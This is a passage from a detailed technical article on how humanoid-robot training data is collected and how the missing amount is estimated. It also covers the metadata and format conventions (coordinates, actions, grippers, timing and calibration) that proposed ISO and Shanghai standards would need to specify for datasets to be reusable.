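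International standards can also shape Chinese ones. SAC's project tables have a column for the international standard that a Chinese one adopts, so once ISO 26264-1 is finished, a Chinese committee could propose it as a GB/T standard with few changes. TC609's group would therefore have to decide whether to wait for ISO or publish first and try to influence the ISO draft. Chinese companies are recording thousands of hours of data in the meantime, which favours publishing first.

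## How robot training data is collected and how much is missing

Companies record these hours themselves because almost no earlier data existed on movements and forces, such as how far wrists turn or how hard fingers press. Developers of language models could draw on centuries of writing and on what billions of people add to the internet every day. The web holds an estimated 300 trillion tokens of text, according to *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a study of training grounds by CAICT, Humanoid Robot (Shanghai) Co. and a testing laboratory.

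Video is the closest thing the internet has to robot training data, and the blogger Peike Li estimates that there are roughly a billion hours of it online. But a cooking clip of a hand lifting a pan does not include the joint angles, force or commands that a robot would need to do the same. Robot training typically requires observations and actions recorded together, as Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *DROID*, and developers cannot easily scrape those from the web. Web data still help at the start. Developers usually take a model that has learned what a towel is from online pictures and text, then teach it to move using real or simulated recordings, as CAICT and Tsinghua University describe in *具身智能发展报告* (2026).

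CAICT distinguishes five ways of recording real data. In three of them a person does the task without a robot. In the other two a robot does it, either under remote control or on its own.

| Route | Price of equipment | Cost of data | Room to scale up | Difficulty of transfer to a robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | Low | High | High |
| Handheld grippers, gloves, wrist cameras | Tens of thousands of yuan per set | Low | High | High |
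| Motion capture | Optical: hundreds of thousands to about a million yuan. Inertial: tens to hundreds of thousands | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Teleoperation | Several hundred thousand yuan per humanoid robot, plus controls | High | Low | Low |
| Robots already at work | As above, in a working deployment | Highest | Low | Low |

The cheap collection methods require the most work afterward, because someone has to convert recordings of people into movements a robot can perform.

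### First-person video

Some robot training data comes from workers who wear a head-mounted camera while doing a job with bare hands. JD.com's version, JoyEgoCam, has two lenses side by side and films 60 frames a second. A motion sensor in the headset takes 200 readings a second. The raw output is two videos, their time stamps and a record of how the head moved. Software has to work out the hand positions from the videos.

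*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by Nvidia researchers, describes how to convert video from a head-mounted camera into robot hand movements. One program tracks the surroundings from frame to frame to reconstruct the camera's path. Another estimates the position of 21 points on the hand relative to the camera. Multiplying the camera's position and orientation in the room (T) by the wrist's position and orientation relative to the camera (H) gives the wrist's position and orientation in the room, W = T × H. Without this step, a hand resting on a table would seem to move whenever the wearer turned their head. The researchers then express each wrist position relative to the start of a short movement, so that it no longer matters where the wearer stood. Finally, in a step called retargeting, an optimisation program looks for the angles of a robot hand's 22 joints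 that best reproduce the human finger positions without bending any joint too far.

The result looks like a robot's trajectory but lacks some of the data. A human recording has no robot joint readings, so Zheng and colleagues gave their model a placeholder instead. The estimated hand positions are noisy, and force is missing altogether, since a hand around a lemon looks much the same whether the fingers are resting or squeezing. The team added about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings of similar tasks, filmed from matching viewpoints. That is little compared with the 20,854 hours of first-person video, but the researchers found it essential for connecting what the model had learned to the robot's own sensors and movements.

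Tracking hands during filming reduces the guesswork. EgoDex, a dataset recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, includes the tracked positions of 25 joints in each hand. Alibaba's Qwen team used 732 of EgoDex's 829 hours, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). The same team got only about 247 hours from Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, two older video collections that total nearly 3,800 hours. Both were filmed to study everyday activities in general, so much of the footage was probably never suitable for teaching hand movements.

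JD released its own collection in April 2026. *EgoLive* (2026), by the company's Joy Future Academy, describes 1,680 hours of video in 65,866 episodes, or about a minute and a half each. Recruited operators filmed 346 tasks in homes, shops, pharmacies and other real settings. Software then added hand positions, depth, outlines of the objects, and written descriptions of each step. JD calls EgoLive the largest open, annotated dataset of its kind. A rival collection from factories, Egocentric-10K, has about six times as many hours but few annotations. *EgoVerse* (2026) pools 1,362 hours from laboratories and companies around the world. JD reports in *JoyAI-RA 0.1* (2026) that adding EgoLive to the training data raised a real robot's average score from 0.56 to 0.74.

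### Handheld grippers and gloves

A collector can hold a pincer shaped like the robot's own instead of filming bare hands. Researchers call this device a universal manipulation interface, or UMI. The person squeezes the handle to close the pincer around an object such as a cup, and a camera mounted on the pincer films roughly what a camera on the robot's wrist would see. One commercial model, the MEgoGripper, records colour and depth images, sound, its own motion, how far it is open and what it touches.

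Recording with a handheld gripper removes much of the translation from human to robot, since nobody has to convert five fingers into two jaws. Software still has to reconstruct the gripper's path and work out how the robot's arm can move its own gripper along it. CAICT rates the difficulty of transfer as high, the same as for video, which seems too harsh for grippers. The same study describes RDT2, a Tsinghua University model trained on more than 10,000 hours of household UMI recordings. The team matched the camera and gripper to the robot's, and the model then worked on different robot bodies without further training. CAICT's category also includes gloves, which still require finger movements to be converted for the robot but can record fine movements that a two-jawed tool cannot.

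Because the equipment is light and cheap, companies can send it to people's homes. The American firm Sunday Robotics has given gloves to more than 2,000 people, who have recorded about 10 million snippets of housework in over 500 homes. In China, AgiBot's data subsidiary 觅蜂科技 says it has produced more than a million hours of data without robots, as Yicai reported in September. But short training courses leave many contributors unskilled, and CAICT lists jerky movements, misunderstood tasks and repeated filming of the same scene among the results.

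The tool also limits what a robot can learn from the recording. A camera on the gripper shows the object at close range but little of the room. *EgoLive* adds that manufacturers typically tailor these grippers to particular robots, and that the method is hard to adapt to robot hands with many joints. The objection is fair, even though JD sells a competing approach. Collectors also can't behave as they would at home. For example, someone folding a shirt with a UMI gripper has to handle the cloth in a special way, because a model cannot learn much from ordinary human folding.

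### Motion capture

Motion capture records the whole body. In an optical system, cameras around a room track a performer's movements from many angles. This is accurate but requires an equipped space. In one of its published dataset requests, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau asks for an optical error below one millimetre. An inertial system uses sensors in a suit to measure joint angles, rotation and acceleration, so the wearer can go anywhere. But the sensors don't measure the wearer's position directly. Software estimates it by adding up thousands of small movements, so errors accumulate.

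In both cases, software fits a skeleton to the measurements and then retargets it to the robot. Suppose the performer reaches for a shelf and the robot has shorter arms. If the robot copies the performer's joint angles, its hand will stop short of the shelf. If the software puts the hand on the shelf instead, the elbow and shoulder have to move differently, and the robot may lose its balance. CAICT warns of distorted movements and lost information at this stage.

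Motion capture works well for movements in which the body matters more than the object. According to CAICT and Tsinghua, the robots that danced at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025 had learned their routines this way. For a task like folding a towel, a motion-capture suit alone records where the arms went but nothing about the cloth, so collectors have to add cameras and gloves.

### Teleoperation

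In teleoperation, a person controls the robot as it does the task, so nobody has to convert a recording of human movements into robot movements. The operator may use a virtual-reality headset, an exoskeleton or a smaller pair of arms that the robot's arms copy. As in the towel example, the robot records its camera images, joint angles and forces, and staff still have to align these recordings in time, remove bad attempts and add descriptions.

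DROID, from 2024, shows how slow this was at universities. The collaborators built 18 identical stations, each with a seven-jointed arm on a wheeled desk, three stereo cameras and Meta Quest 2 headset controllers. Software picked a random task from a list for each attempt so that operators would not favour the easy ones. It also prompted them occasionally to move a camera, change the lighting or swap the objects in the scene. After about 20 minutes of recordings, operators moved the desk somewhere new.

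Over twelve months, 50 people recorded 76,000 successful attempts in 564 scenes, totalling 350 hours, or an average of seven hours per person. Khazatsky and colleagues also released about 16,000 failed attempts, which they left out of the total. Although they chose variety over volume, and few of the collectors can have worked on it full-time, 350 hours is still little data for a year's work at 13 institutions.

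Chinese companies have since organized the work into shifts. Xia Hualin, who heads the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center's site, told Yicai that an operator there works for about eight hours and records for about six. Operators spend the rest of the shift arranging props and tidying up. After three quality checks, three or four of the six recorded hours remain. The site can produce 180,000 hours of data a year, including recordings made without robots. AgiBot's site in Shanghai, which produced the open AgiBot World datasets, has replicas of homes, restaurants, factories, shops and offices. Its operators perform more than 200 detailed tasks with over 3,000 kinds of object.

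CAICT, citing the business database IT桔子, puts the cost at about 275 yuan per usable hour for a large operation. The figure includes wages, depreciation of the equipment and the staged surroundings. A small operation can pay several thousand yuan an hour, which helps explain why so many companies want large sites. Sellers ask roughly 300 to 1,000 yuan per usable hour, according to 摩根商研所.

Even good teleoperation misses some of what happens in real work. Zhang Yufeng of Wujie Dongli told Yicai that operators at collection sites move slowly because they have no production target, and that the staged scenes lack the randomness of a real shop or factory. The recordings also suit the robot used to make them better than any other robot, so a developer who changes to a robot with different arms may have to record many of the tasks again.

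### Robots already at work

A robot that sorts parcels for a customer can record the same signals as a teleoperated robot while it works, along with failures, rare events and the moments when a person had to take over. Developers have to mark which actions were autonomous, which a person controlled and how each attempt ended, because a model that learns by imitation would otherwise copy the mistakes as readily as the successes.

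These recordings can improve a robot quickly. The American company Dyna Robotics trained its DYNA-1 model on data recorded while the model was at work. CAICT and Tsinghua report that within six weeks it went from a single success to working for 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 percent. However, this was one model doing a limited job, and a robot that becomes excellent at one job does not necessarily produce much data that helps with others.

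Getting the first robots into a workplace is the harder part. Xi Yue of Robotera told Yicai that one or two robots on trial collect too little data, but customers accept more only once the robots are reasonably capable. Xi's rule of thumb is that robots should reach 70 points out of 100 before deployment and learn the rest on the job. Moving from a trial to larger numbers took several months with one logistics customer. Factories cannot tolerate many errors on a moving line, and families may not want a robot recording in their kitchen. CAICT rates this route as the most expensive and expects it to supply small amounts of valuable data for now.

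### Simulated and synthetic data

Developers can also generate data in a simulator, where a program calculates how a virtual robot and virtual objects move, collide and fall. Once someone has built a virtual kitchen, the program can change the lighting, swap the cups and repeat a task thousands of times. It records every position exactly, so much of the labelling costs almost nothing. The Chinese company Galbot says its simulation system can generate around a billion items of robot data in a week, far more than any physical collection site could. Another method uses world models to generate video of robots at work.

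The quality of simulated data depends on how well the simulator matches reality. CAICT and Tsinghua rate simulated data as medium in quality, efficiency and cost. Simulators work well for teaching a robot to navigate a building. They are weaker for tasks where the robot has to press, slide or squeeze, because programmers must simplify friction and how soft materials deform. A robot that has practised on virtual towels may mishandle a damp one. Different simulators also use different file formats, coordinate systems and physical settings, so their output is no easier to combine than real recordings.

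According to Huawei Cloud, GB/Z 220-2026, the guidance document on data generation platforms, describes how a platform should divide its functions and the capabilities it should have for synthesising data, labelling it and checking it by simulation. This check matters because generated video can look convincing even when a robot's fingers pass through a cup's handle.

Huawei Cloud also claims that companies can use the document to collect only 20 percent of their training samples and generate the other 80 percent. It offers no experiment to support this, and it sells a platform that generates data. The percentages also don't measure how much a model learns from each sample. If the virtual cloth is too stiff, a thousand variations of the same fold will all contain that error. Simulation can still reduce the work of collecting real data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a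 post on the robotics blog It Can Think, describes an experiment in which researchers expanded 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones. The blogger doubts that such a ratio would hold indefinitely and assumes ten hours of simulation for each hour of robot data.

### The shortage estimate

The most widely quoted figure for the missing data, about 10 million hours, comes from a forecast in a post on the newsletter site Substack. CAICT reported the forecast, and ChinaTechNews presents it as CAICT's own estimate of what a robot model needs. One of the forecast's several assumptions is that robots will have their "ChatGPT moment", a sudden jump in general usefulness, with a model of 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Such a model needs about 1.1 trillion tokens of training data, according to a rule borrowed from language models. A token here is a piece of the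 robot's predicted action.

The remaining steps are simple arithmetic:

- A robot that takes 8 control steps a second, with 3 tokens a step, produces 24 tokens a second, or 86,400 an hour.
- At 2 useful hours a day for 300 days, it works 600 hours a year and produces about 51.8 million tokens.
- Dividing 1.1 trillion by 51.8 million gives about 21,200 robots working for one year.
- Together they would record about 12.7 million hours.

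The industry has the means to collect that much data. At 275 yuan an hour, 12.7 million hours would cost about 3.5 billion yuan. Investors had put 73.5 billion yuan into Chinese embodied AI and robotics companies by December 2025, according to CAICT and Tsinghua. At the Beijing site's rate of three or four valid hours a shift, the work would take about 12,000 operators one year. China's manufacturers shipped nearly twice the required number of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. If the forecast were right, a few large companies could end the shortage within a couple of years, given enough money and organisation.

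The weakest assumption is the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is borrowed from text models. Researchers derived it to divide a fixed computing budget well between a bigger model and more data, not to measure how much data a model needs to become useful. Developers often train small language models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and they can reuse scarce data several times.

The size of the model is just as uncertain. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, most leading robot models have 5 to 14 billion parameters because they have to run fast enough on affordable hardware inside the robot. Under the same rule, a model with 5 billion parameters would need about 1.2 million hours, and one with 14 billion about 3.2 million. If robots keep using models of today's size, the estimate falls by three-quarters to nine-tenths.

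The token count for robot data also depends on how often movements are recorded. DROID's robots took 15 control steps a second, not 8. At that rate, 6.8 million hours would contain the same 1.1 trillion tokens, but recording the same movement nearly twice as often does not teach a robot nearly twice as much. The count of 3 tokens per step also leaves out the camera images, which would add hundreds of tokens each.

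It Can Think makes the opposite correction. Successive pictures from a robot are almost identical, so the blogger counts only 10 useful tokens a second and sets a target of 2 trillion, which requires about 56 million useful hours. Assuming a robot records something useful only a tenth of the time, the blogger estimates that this would take roughly 70,000 robot-years. The post then estimates that 1,000 robots, together with large amounts of simulation and human video, could reach the target in less than a year. This last estimate depends almost entirely on how much each substitute is worth, and the blogger admits to guessing.

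Some evidence suggests that robot models improve predictably with more data. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 327 papers and considered the question relatively unexplored. Zheng and colleagues have since found a regular improvement between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. But the forecast of 12.7 million hours is about 600 times the top of that range, and it counts only robot recordings. A steady improvement would also not show how much data a robot needs to become generally useful.

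### How much data exists

CAICT puts the world's supply of high-quality real data at between several hundred thousand and a million hours. Li reports that the investment firm Bessemer estimates about 300,000 usable hours of robot manipulation. If 12.7 million hours are needed, the supply would be too small by a factor of between 13 and 42. For a model with 5 billion parameters, however, the upper estimate of supply would almost be enough. 摩根商研所 makes the gap look larger by saying that CAICT sees a need for "tens of millions" of hours (数千万), when CAICT wrote of a quantity on the order of ten million.

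The supply figures are at least as uncertain as the estimate of need, because there is no agreed standard for which hours count. 觅蜂科技 alone claims as many high-quality hours as the upper end of CAICT's estimate for the whole world. JD wants to collect 10 million hours within two years. CAICT expects the training grounds now open in China to produce on the order of 10 million hours in 2026. That forecast looks optimistic, because the little over 70 sites would have to average about 140,000 hours each, not far below the capacity of the Beijing centre.

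The 10-million-hour figure also refers to raw recordings. If other sites lose the same share to quality checks as Beijing's does, between 5 and 7 million hours would remain, before anyone converts them for a different robot. Many of those recordings would also be similar. CAICT finds that sites that replicate household settings still concentrate on folding clothes and towels and tidying tables. Yao Maoqing, the chairman of 觅蜂科技, has said even a million hours of a single repeated task may have little training value.

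## What a recording must contain to be reusable

Even a varied recording has little value to a buyer who cannot interpret it. The staff who made it know which robot they used, where the cameras were and whether a higher gripper value means open or closed, but a laboratory that receives the files has only the data and the metadata (the description stored with the data). Suppose a site sends a laboratory a forty-second recording of a towel task, made with two robot arms, three cameras and an operator wearing a headset. The laboratory needs eight kinds of information to interpret it.

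| Part of the record | In the towel episode | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot body | Maker and model, arm lengths, joints, type of gripper | The same joint angles put another robot's hand in a different place |
| Sensors | Position, lens data, resolution and frame rate of each camera; type of force sensor | Nobody can work out where in the room a towel corner lies |
| Scene | Table height, lighting, size and starting position of the towel | A buyer cannot tell whether a thousand episodes differ from each other |
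| Instruction | "Fold the towel in half", and the moments at which the task starts and ends | The model cannot connect the movement with the request |
| States | Joint angles, gripper opening and forces, with units and times | The numbers have no physical meaning |
| Actions | The operator's commands, and whether they refer to joints or to the hand | A robot that repeats the commands may move somewhere else |
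| Outcome | Whether the fold succeeded and, if not, where it failed | The model imitates failures |
| Processing history | Frames removed, values smoothed or rescaled, software version | Later users mistake the effects of editing for the robot's behaviour |

Many published datasets lack even the first entry. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular open-source library for robot learning and the datasets that people share in its format. By September 2025 there were more than 16,000 such datasets, and 2,370 of them gave the robot type as "unknown". Cadene and colleagues call these 2,370 datasets faulty, but users had downloaded them more than 700,000 times.

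The name of a robot arm is often not enough either, because laboratories fit the same arm with different grippers and hands. *PDRVLA* (2026), which trained a robot model on pooled data, therefore recorded the robot, the arm and the hand in three separate fields. Where the metadata were missing or contradictory, it had to use the documentation and the videos.

Processing history is easy to overlook because an edited recording looks complete. *SCAP* (2026), another paper on training robot models, describes removing idle moments from 300 demonstrations. A moment counted as idle if no joint moved by more than a ten-thousandth of a radian and the gripper opening changed by less than a tenth of a millimetre. The researchers then exported the remaining pictures as ordinary video at 30 frames a second. If an operator had paused for two seconds to let a towel settle, the video would not show the pause.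 The researchers kept the original times, so a later user could restore it, but someone with only the video would conclude that the robot need not wait.

### The ISO working group's proposal

Liu and colleagues propose that every dataset carry three descriptions, which they collectively call a "dataset passport". The group includes the convenor and the project leader of the ISO work on humanoid robot datasets.

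The episode schema is a fixed structure for recording the robot body, scene, task, sensor data, movements, annotations and outcome of one physical event. Because these are linked, a user who finds a sudden rise in gripping force in a recording of cloth folding can see which gripper produced it, which cloth it was handling, and whether the fold worked. Many datasets instead consist of a folder of videos and a table of numbers, and the user has to guess how they relate.

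The physical-coherence record lists the sensors' clocks, the rules for timestamping readings, the camera calibration, the arrangement of the robot's joints, the units, and the position of each sensor relative to the others. This information lets a user check whether a picture, a joint angle and a force reading still describe the same moment.

The lifecycle record documents where a dataset came from and how people may use it. It includes the dataset's purpose, collection method, processing steps, labelling rules, access conditions, version and known limitations, and whether the data are real or synthetic. It also covers user feedback and the decision to withdraw the dataset.

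These three descriptions would apply to all humanoid robot data. Liu and colleagues want to add a separate profile for each of four capabilities, because a robot that walks and a robot that folds things produce different data. Each profile would define where an episode begins and ends, which measurements it needs, how to divide it into phases, how accurate the timing and positions must be, and how to describe success or failure.

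The manipulation profile, which covers tasks such as towel folding, would include the grasp, the contact forces, the tools and the changing state of the object. The locomotion profile would need the ground's slope and friction, each foot's contact with it, and any stumble, fall or recovery. The profile for interaction with people would include speech, gaze, gestures and whose turn it is to speak, with special care for private information. The decision-making profile would record the goal, the plan, the robot's uncertainty and any human intervention.

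The division is sensible, but real tasks will involve more than one profile. If someone asks a humanoid robot to fetch a towel from the next room and fold it, the robot listens, plans, walks and folds. Each profile could start and end the episode at different points, and the proposal does not explain how to reconcile these differences.

Paperwork could also become a problem. A company with its own database can fill in most of the fields automatically, while a small laboratory may have to do it by hand. Liu and colleagues argue that common structures reduce the work. They cite a data platform on which automation cut one stage of building a dataset from 926 seconds to 26 and made the whole process about six times as fast. However, three of them helped build that platform, and the comparison was between automated and manual work, so it does not show how much of the gain a shared standard would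 bring.

### The Shanghai guideline

The Shanghai AI industry association (SAIAS) had already addressed some of this in its 2024 guideline, *Construction Guidelines for Corpus of Embodied Intelligence* (T/SAIAS 018-2024). The guideline divides a dataset into clips and each clip into "ticks". A tick contains everything the sensors recorded in one short interval, such as 100 milliseconds at ten frames a second.

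The guideline is most thorough on sensors. SAIAS asks for the serial number, type, sampling rate and calibration of each one. Its metadata list also includes a time, a unique identifier, the type of robot, the joint positions, the layout of the surroundings and the text of the instruction. These fields cover much of the episode schema and the physical-coherence record.

The guideline's metadata list has no entry for whether the task succeeded, so a producer could follow it and still mix failed folds with successful ones. The guideline also does not call for producers to specify how they define actions, for example as joint angles or hand positions. It sets out how to clean data but does not require a record of what the cleaning removed.

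Parts of the text seem to come from work on self-driving cars. It lists steering, acceleration, braking and movement as control commands, and it places the origin of the robot's coordinate system at the centre of the front or rear axle. The labels include vehicles, pedestrians and road signs. A two-armed robot at a table has no axle, so laboratories have to choose their own origin and may choose different ones.

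Mismatched axis directions could cause worse trouble. In the 2024 text, the robot's x-axis points forward, y to the right and z up. Robotics researchers usually point y to the left, as *PDRVLA* does. If their software read a file that followed the Shanghai guideline and didn't convert the coordinates, a towel corner 20 centimetres to the robot's right would appear 20 centimetres to its left.

SAIAS has since drafted a revision that turns the y-axis to the left. It adds the robot's maker and model, the tool at the end of its arm, and the URDF file, a widely used text description of a robot's links and joints. The draft also names HDF5 and LeRobot among the file formats that producers should support, where the 2024 text had mostly listed formats for single kinds of data, such as MP4 for video. The draft still has no metadata entry for the outcome. Its example of a tick is also less clear than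 before, because it now gives 30 frames a second but still equates one frame with 100 milliseconds, although a frame at that rate lasts about 33 milliseconds.

### The file formats in use

Developers mostly exchange robot data in four kinds of file. One of them, LeRobot, stores states and actions in tables with one row for each moment, camera pictures in compressed MP4 videos, and the description in small text files. *BEAVR* (2025), a paper on a system for steering robots in virtual reality, notes that LeRobot lets a developer request a picture together with those from a tenth or two tenths of a second earlier, which helps a model recognise movement.

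RLDS arranges a dataset as a series of episodes, each made of steps that contain an observation and an action. Many of the older shared datasets use RLDS, which works with Google's TensorFlow software. HDF5 is a general scientific format that stores a tree of named tables in one file. Its users choose the names, so one laboratory may call a measurement "qpos" while another calls the same measurement "joint_state".

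ROS is software that many robots use to pass messages between their parts, and a ROS recording, or "bag", is a log of those messages. A bag keeps each sensor's readings at their own rate, but a LeRobot table has one rate for all its rows, which the developer has to choose when converting the bag. If a force sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the table has 30 rows a second, 97 percent of the force readings are lost unless the developer stores them separately. The lost readings could include a brief jolt as the gripper touches a tabletop.

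Developers who pool data often encounter several of these formats at once. *ABot-M0* (2026) combined six open datasets and found two incompatible versions of LeRobot, RLDS and dataset-specific formats. In some files, nobody had specified whether a number in the action stood for a movement, a rotation or the gripper.

The formats treat pictures and numbers differently because pictures take up far more space. A modest camera recording 640 × 480 pixels, at three bytes per pixel and 30 pictures a second, produces about 27.6 megabytes a second before compression. Seven joint angles of four bytes each, recorded at the same rate, produce 840 bytes a second, so the camera produces about 33,000 times as much data as the arm. Three such cameras would produce 3.3 gigabytes during the towel episode, compared with 34 kilobytes for the joints of one arm.

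These figures agree with the range Liu and colleagues report, from about 800 bytes a second for movement alone to 246 megabytes a second for a robot with many sensors. In 2024, SAIAS recommended six cameras and a four-terabyte drive for each robot. At SAIAS's minimum video quality of 1920 × 1080 pixels and 25 frames a second, uncompressed video from all six cameras would fill that drive in about 70 minutes.

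Joint readings and metadata take up so little space that leaving them out saves almost nothing. Transferring the video is what costs money, and the Shanghai guideline's formula for the connection speed is wrong. It multiplies the file size by 3,600, as if converting hours to seconds, but the transfer time is already in seconds. Sending the 3.3 gigabytes in one minute takes about 440 megabits a second, but the formula gives 1.6 million. The draft revision still contains the error.

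### What a conversion can change

A shared file format makes data easier to open but not necessarily compatible. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, makes this point about hand positions, which different datasets record relative to the robot's base, a camera, the hand itself or a fixed point in the room.

In *LDA-1B*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted more than 30,000 hours of recordings to the LeRobot format, but still had to align the coordinate systems of the different robots and human hands manually. About 10,000 of those hours were human videos with no action data, which the format accepted just as it did complete robot episodes.

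*SCAP* gives an idea of how much data can be lost in a conversion. It audited about 14,700 hours from well-known datasets and kept 9,800 after checks. The largest losses were 2,400 hours without hand positions and 2,000 hours that the team could not validate. The audit kept none of the 936 hours from a LeRobot copy of Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many laboratories. These losses partly reflect the team's needs, since a developer who trains only on joint angles could have used some of the rejected hours.

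#### Joint angles and hand positions

Some datasets describe a movement by the angles of the joints and others by the position of the hand. The same robot can appear both ways, as *REKI* (2026) notes of the datasets that its team combined. Anyone with the robot's URDF file can calculate the hand position from the angles. For a flat arm with an upper arm and forearm of 30 centimetres each, shoulder angle a and elbow angle b, the hand is at

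x = 30 cos a + 30 cos(a + b)

y = 30 sin a + 30 sin(a + b)

With the shoulder at 0 degrees and the elbow at 90, the hand's x and y coordinates are both 30 centimetres. A shoulder at 90 degrees and an elbow at −90 put the hand in the same place, but with the elbow on the other side. If a file records only the hand position, users can't tell which posture the robot used, and one of the two might knock over a cup next to the towel.

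A wrong sign has a larger effect. If the elbow's bend is positive in a dataset but negative in the software's convention, the hand in the first posture moves to y = −30, 60 centimetres away. *REKI* reports finding and correcting a reversed elbow joint of this kind in InternData, a large set of simulated recordings.

Joint angles cannot always be converted to hand positions. *PrimeSim* (2026) calculated hand positions from URDF files where possible and excluded datasets that had neither hand positions nor usable joint commands. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) converted hand positions to the camera's point of view only for datasets with the necessary calibration, and otherwise kept the original joint commands to avoid adding errors.

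#### Absolute and relative actions

Suppose a robot's hand is 40 centimetres from its base and moves 2 centimetres further away in each of three steps. A dataset can record the actions as distances from the base (42, 44, 46), changes at each step (2, 2, 2) or distances from the starting point (2, 4, 6). All three are correct, and all fit into a column called "action". A robot that treated the relative value 2 as an absolute one would try to pull its hand back to 2 centimetres from its base.

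Datasets also differ in whether the recorded action is what the operator commanded or what the robot then did. *SCAP* used the next measured position as the action in its own demonstrations. *PDRVLA* used the commanded position where a dataset provided it and the next measured position elsewhere.

The difference between the commanded and measured gripper positions matters most when the robot touches something. An operator who wants a firm grip on a towel commands the gripper to close completely, but the cloth stops it at, say, 8 millimetres. A model trained on the command learns to squeeze, while one trained on the measurement learns to close to 8 millimetres, which may barely hold the cloth.

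#### Grippers, rotations and scales

Gripper values are easy to misread if a recording doesn't state which end of the scale means "open". *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists this among the definitions that vary between datasets even for the same robot, and uses larger values for a wider opening. *SCAP* and *PDRVLA* also use 0 for closed and 1 for open.

Recording a gripper's opening on a scale from 0 to 1 makes different grippers comparable but hides their size. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extended this scale to human hands, using the distance d between thumb and index finger to calculate (d − closed) / (open − closed), limited to between 0 and 1. If a person's fingertips are 1 centimetre apart when closed and 11 when open, a 4-centimetre grip gives 0.3. On a robot gripper that opens to 8 centimetres, 0.3 means 2.4 centimetres, so a robot that copied the number would press much harder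 on a 4-centimetre roll of cloth than the person did. *PrimeSim* reduced gripper commands to open or closed, which avoids the scaling problem but discards every position in between.

Rotations can be misread in a similar way. Many datasets record the direction of a hand as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. Three of them (x, y, z) relate to the axis of the rotation and the fourth (w) to the angle. Some developers write w last and others write it first. With w last, (0, 0, 0, 1) means no rotation. Software that expects w first reads the same numbers as half a turn about the vertical axis, so a gripper that should face the towel faces away from it.

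Developers also rescale numbers before training. *REKI* mapped each component of the action to a range from −1 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in each dataset after excluding the most extreme one percent at either end. If the hand moves by up to 1 centimetre per step in one dataset and 4 centimetres in another, a value of 0.5 means 5 millimetres in the first and 2 centimetres in the second. Anyone who has the smallest and largest values used can reverse the calculation, so those values belong in the processing history.

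### Alignment in time

Each sensor has its own delay. A camera needs time to expose and transmit a picture, while a joint sensor reports almost at once. If the computer notes when a picture arrived instead of when the camera took it, the picture seems to be later than it was. The resulting error in position is the speed of the movement multiplied by the difference in time. For a hand that moves at 0.5 metres a second and a picture that is 40 milliseconds out,

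0.5 m/s × 0.040 s = 0.02 m

A timing fault can put a moving hand 2 centimetres from where the picture shows it. This hardly matters while the arm crosses an empty table, but it is enough to make the hand miss the corner of a towel. The error is zero when the hand is at rest and grows with its speed, so the fault can go unnoticed with a slow operator and appear when a faster one takes over.

At this speed, the 16-millisecond limit in one of Beijing's published dataset requests corresponds to 8 millimetres of movement. The Shanghai guideline describes a 100-millisecond tick as synchronised, but two readings at opposite ends of it could be almost 5 centimetres apart.

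For laser scanners, which measure distances with light, SAIAS originally limited the timing error to 10 microseconds, in which a hand moving at half a metre a second travels five thousandths of a millimetre. The draft revision allows 10 milliseconds, a thousand times as much, in which the hand travels 5 millimetres. The first limit was far stricter than folding a towel requires, and the second is probably adequate for most household tasks. *ABot-M0* reports a related problem with recordings that have only five frames a second, between which the hand travels 10 centimetres.

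Liu and colleagues support their case for careful timing with measurements from *The Matter of Time* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a study of synchronisation in mobile robots such as self-driving vehicles:

- For a system that detects objects with a camera and a laser scanner, the tolerable timing error fell from 273 milliseconds at 5 metres a second to 34 at 40 metres a second. The test required the estimated outline of an object to overlap sufficiently with the true one.
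- A 40-millisecond offset between a camera and a motion sensor led to errors of up to 10 metres and 3 degrees when a machine estimated its own path.
- When two machines' clocks differed by 849 milliseconds, an estimated speed of 6.30 metres a second became 2.34.

The first result fits the simple formula very well, since both limits correspond to about 1.4 metres of travel. That may be acceptable for detecting a car, but it is not a useful guide for folding a towel. The error of 10 metres does not carry over to a fixed arm either, because a moving machine accumulates errors as it adds up many small estimates of its path, whereas an arm bolted to a table measures its joint angles directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the examples come from mobile robots and use them only to show that timing changes what combined data mean. Comparable measurements on robot hands would be a stronger basis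 for a numerical limit.

No single limit would suit every task. Systems that let an operator feel forces commonly update 1,000 times a second, so single milliseconds matter for contact. Viewers notice a mismatch between sound and picture only when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 late, according to broadcasting guidance that Liu and colleagues cite. This difference is a good argument for their separate profiles.

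A constant delay does little lasting harm if the producer measures and reports it, because the user can shift the pictures by that amount. A delay that varies from picture to picture is much harder to correct. Machines that synchronise their clocks over a network can keep the variation to about 100 microseconds, so recording sites can avoid most of the problem with existing equipment.

### Alignment in space

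A camera on the robot's wrist shows the towel from the wrist's point of view. To find the towel in the room, software has to go through a chain of coordinate systems, from the camera to the hand, from the hand to the robot's base and from the base to the room. Each link is a transform, a table of numbers that combines a rotation with a shift. For a point p on the towel,

p(room) = T(base → room) × T(hand → base) × T(camera → hand) × p(camera)

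Staff at the site measure the first transform when they set up the robot. The second changes constantly, and software calculates it from the joint angles and the arm's dimensions. The third depends on how the camera is mounted, and technicians determine it through calibration, for example by filming a printed pattern from several hand positions. If any of the three is missing, a user cannot work out where something in the picture is in the room.

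Small errors in the angles grow with distance. If the calibration is wrong by 1 degree, or 0.01745 radians, a point 0.8 metres from the camera shifts by

0.8 m × 0.01745 = 0.014 m

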